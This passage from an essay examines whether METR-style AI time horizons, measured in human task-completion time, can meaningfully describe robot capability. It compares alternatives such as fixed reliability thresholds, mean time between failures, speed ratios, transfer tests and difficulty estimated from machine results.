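Defenders of time horizons can accept all of these examples. METR fits a separate curve to each domain and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

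On this view, human time is a convenient unit for describing ability within a domain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compare it to the Lexile scale for reading, which also ties an abstract measure of ability to something people can interpret. Most readers learn more from "half of all two-minute computer tasks" than from a benchmark score of 40%.

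Growth rates in time horizons can be compared across domains even when the horizons themselves cannot. In his note for METR, Kwa wrote that the long-run trend mattered more than the exact horizon of any model. Computer use shows why this could be useful for robotics. Its horizon of a minute or two was far shorter than that for software, but its growth rate suggested that it lagged software by about two years.

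METR found no domain in which time horizons were clearly growing more slowly than exponentially. It suggested that even where AI can replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. That is a bold extrapolation for physical work. METR acknowledged that its main example of a domain with short horizons was computer use, and that it did not know whether other such domains would catch up or stagnate.

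### What the shared unit hides

Comparing time horizons across domains doesn't show which system does harder tasks, is more useful or has greater general ability. A list ordered by horizon would put a chess engine first at decades, then Tesla's driving software at about 20 hours, Claude Mythos Preview's programming at 16 hours or more, and a language model making coffee at two minutes. The driving software's longer horizon doesn't make it a better programmer than Claude, and the chess engine can't drive.

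Stating all these results in hours can also lead people to assume that an hour-long task is equally difficult in every domain. Epoch AI's essay reports that some readers took METR's software result to mean that AI could do most of what people do in an hour. The essay adds that METR's researchers probably don't believe this. People can easily leave out a warning about domains when they repeat the number.

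A less familiar problem with comparing growth rates is that doubling times depend on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Two domains can therefore make identical gains in success and have doubling times that differ more than sevenfold. In Mertens and colleagues' results, the success rate of leading models on office tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to 70% in 15 months. With the study's slope of about 0.08 per doubling of task length, the task length at which models achieve a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. With a slope of 0.6, the same improvement would be one doubling every 20 months, about the rate METR found for Tesla.

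The growth rates of software and robot horizons can be compared even if one kind of task is harder by a constant amount, but the comparison requires measuring how steeply difficulty rises with human completion time in each domain. Robot estimates so far are based on assumed slopes or a handful of tasks.

Even within software, a doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a curve that could bend. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the AI systems, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

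Physical tasks may have flat stretches at other lengths. If they do, a robot's horizon could rise sharply after a small improvement, or barely change after a large one. Nguyen and Fithian consider robotics a promising area for this kind of measure, but they caution that human time may not be the best way to rate the tasks' difficulty.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader objection that no measure of AI ability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. If that is right, replacing human time with another measure won't solve the problem, though the new measure may be more informative about a particular use.

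### Fixed reliability and time between failures

For robots at work, one option is to set the success rate the job requires and list the tasks on which the robot reaches it. A 50% horizon, by contrast, may describe a robot that no business would use. But showing that a robot is highly reliable takes a lot of testing. If attempts are independent, a robot must succeed 299 times in a row to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 99%. At five minutes per attempt, that takes about 25 hours. Showing 99.9% takes nearly 3,000 successes in a row.

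A fixed threshold also hides progress below it, since a robot that improves from 20% to 90% success still fails a 99% standard. A 99% horizon doesn't help much, because with a slope of 0.6 it is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A robot with a 50% horizon of one minute would have a 99% horizon of 0.3 seconds, which is shorter than almost any task. METR avoids 99% horizons even for software, partly because the tasks needed to measure them would be too short to design and time easily.

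Mean time between failures can be measured without human completion times, yet it can give the same information as a horizon. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) treats the horizon as another way to express the error rate, since halving the error rate roughly doubles the horizon. A drop in the error rate from 0.2% to 0.1% per step can look trivial, but the equivalent rise in the horizon from about 350 steps to 700 looks like a breakthrough. Which measure is more useful depends on whether one failure ruins the whole job.

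Mean time between failures doesn't show how a robot's reliability differs between tasks. A robot that folds towels for a week without a mistake may be unable to unlock a door, and averaging its failures over a shift that includes both jobs would mostly show how often each one came up.

### Speed and transfer

METR suggests that speed may matter more than a time horizon in domains where longer tasks aren't harder. The simplest measure of a robot's speed is its completion time divided by a person's. In Zhao and colleagues' RoboClock benchmark, a robot must finish within a time limit to pass. The benchmark uses three limits, which for many laboratory tasks are about 4, 2.2 and 1.25 times a reference time. For example, the robot has 4.69, 2.63 or 1.48 seconds to lift a beaker after an alarm.

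A speed ratio calculated only from successful attempts ignores failures. *Body-Grounded Replanning for Physically Adaptive Manipulation* (2026) counts each failed attempt as lasting the full time limit, which was 45 seconds on its real robot, so the average reflects both speed and reliability.

But the average depends on the time limit. One robot might always finish in 40 seconds, while another finishes in 20 seconds but fails half the time. With a 45-second limit, the second robot looks better, averaging 32.5 seconds against 40. With a 90-second limit, its average rises to 55 seconds and the first robot looks better. Neither average accounts for the damage a failure can cause, such as a broken glass.

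Transfer tests, which use objects, rooms or tasks that were not in the robot's training data, capture a source of difficulty that human time misses. But they have no natural unit, so nobody can say whether an unfamiliar lock is a bigger change than an unfamiliar kitchen. Outsiders may not know what a company trained its robot on, and a test stops measuring transfer once a later model has trained on similar objects. Researchers could keep replacing the objects, but then results from different years would come from different tests.

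*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends tracking milestones instead of reducing ability to a single number. Holson's household challenges work this way. A video of a robot peeling an orange is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how far the robot is from the next milestone.

### Letting the machines' results set the difficulty

Researchers can also estimate difficulty the way test designers normally do, from the successes and failures of the machines being tested. If most robots can fold a towel but few can use a key, using a key is rated as harder, even if both tasks take a person ten seconds. This method would also identify tasks that are quicker for people but harder for robots, which human completion time doesn't show.

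*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tried to put software and other computer-based tasks on one time scale. It estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, using only the models' successes and failures. On METR's tasks, the estimated difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. The paper used this relationship to predict human times for other benchmarks, and found that models' time horizons doubled roughly every six months.

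Nguyen and Fithian made a similar estimate of each system's ability. Their rescaled estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than the horizons from their own improved curve did. They suggest that METR's chart may measure general ability on its software tasks well, even where its values in hours and minutes are misleading.

Difficulty estimated from machine results has no everyday meaning until someone links it to a quantity such as human time. This approach also can't rank tasks that every machine fails, which is why Liu and colleagues excluded unsolved problems from a set of cybersecurity tasks. For robots, many household chores would probably have to be left out for the same reason.

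The third drawback is a shortage of shared tests. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of possible model-task pairs. Robot companies mostly test their own machines on tasks they choose themselves, so a similar table for robots would be nearly empty. Robots also differ in ways that language models don't. A sleeve that is impossible for a wide gripper may be easy for a narrow one, so the task may have no single difficulty for all robots.

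If several robots attempted a large set of common tasks, researchers could plot the estimated difficulty of each task against the time a person needs to complete it. Software and physical tasks might then form two parallel lines, which would support separate horizons with comparable growth rates. If the physical tasks showed no clear trend, human time would not be a useful measure of their difficulty, whichever curve researchers fitted.
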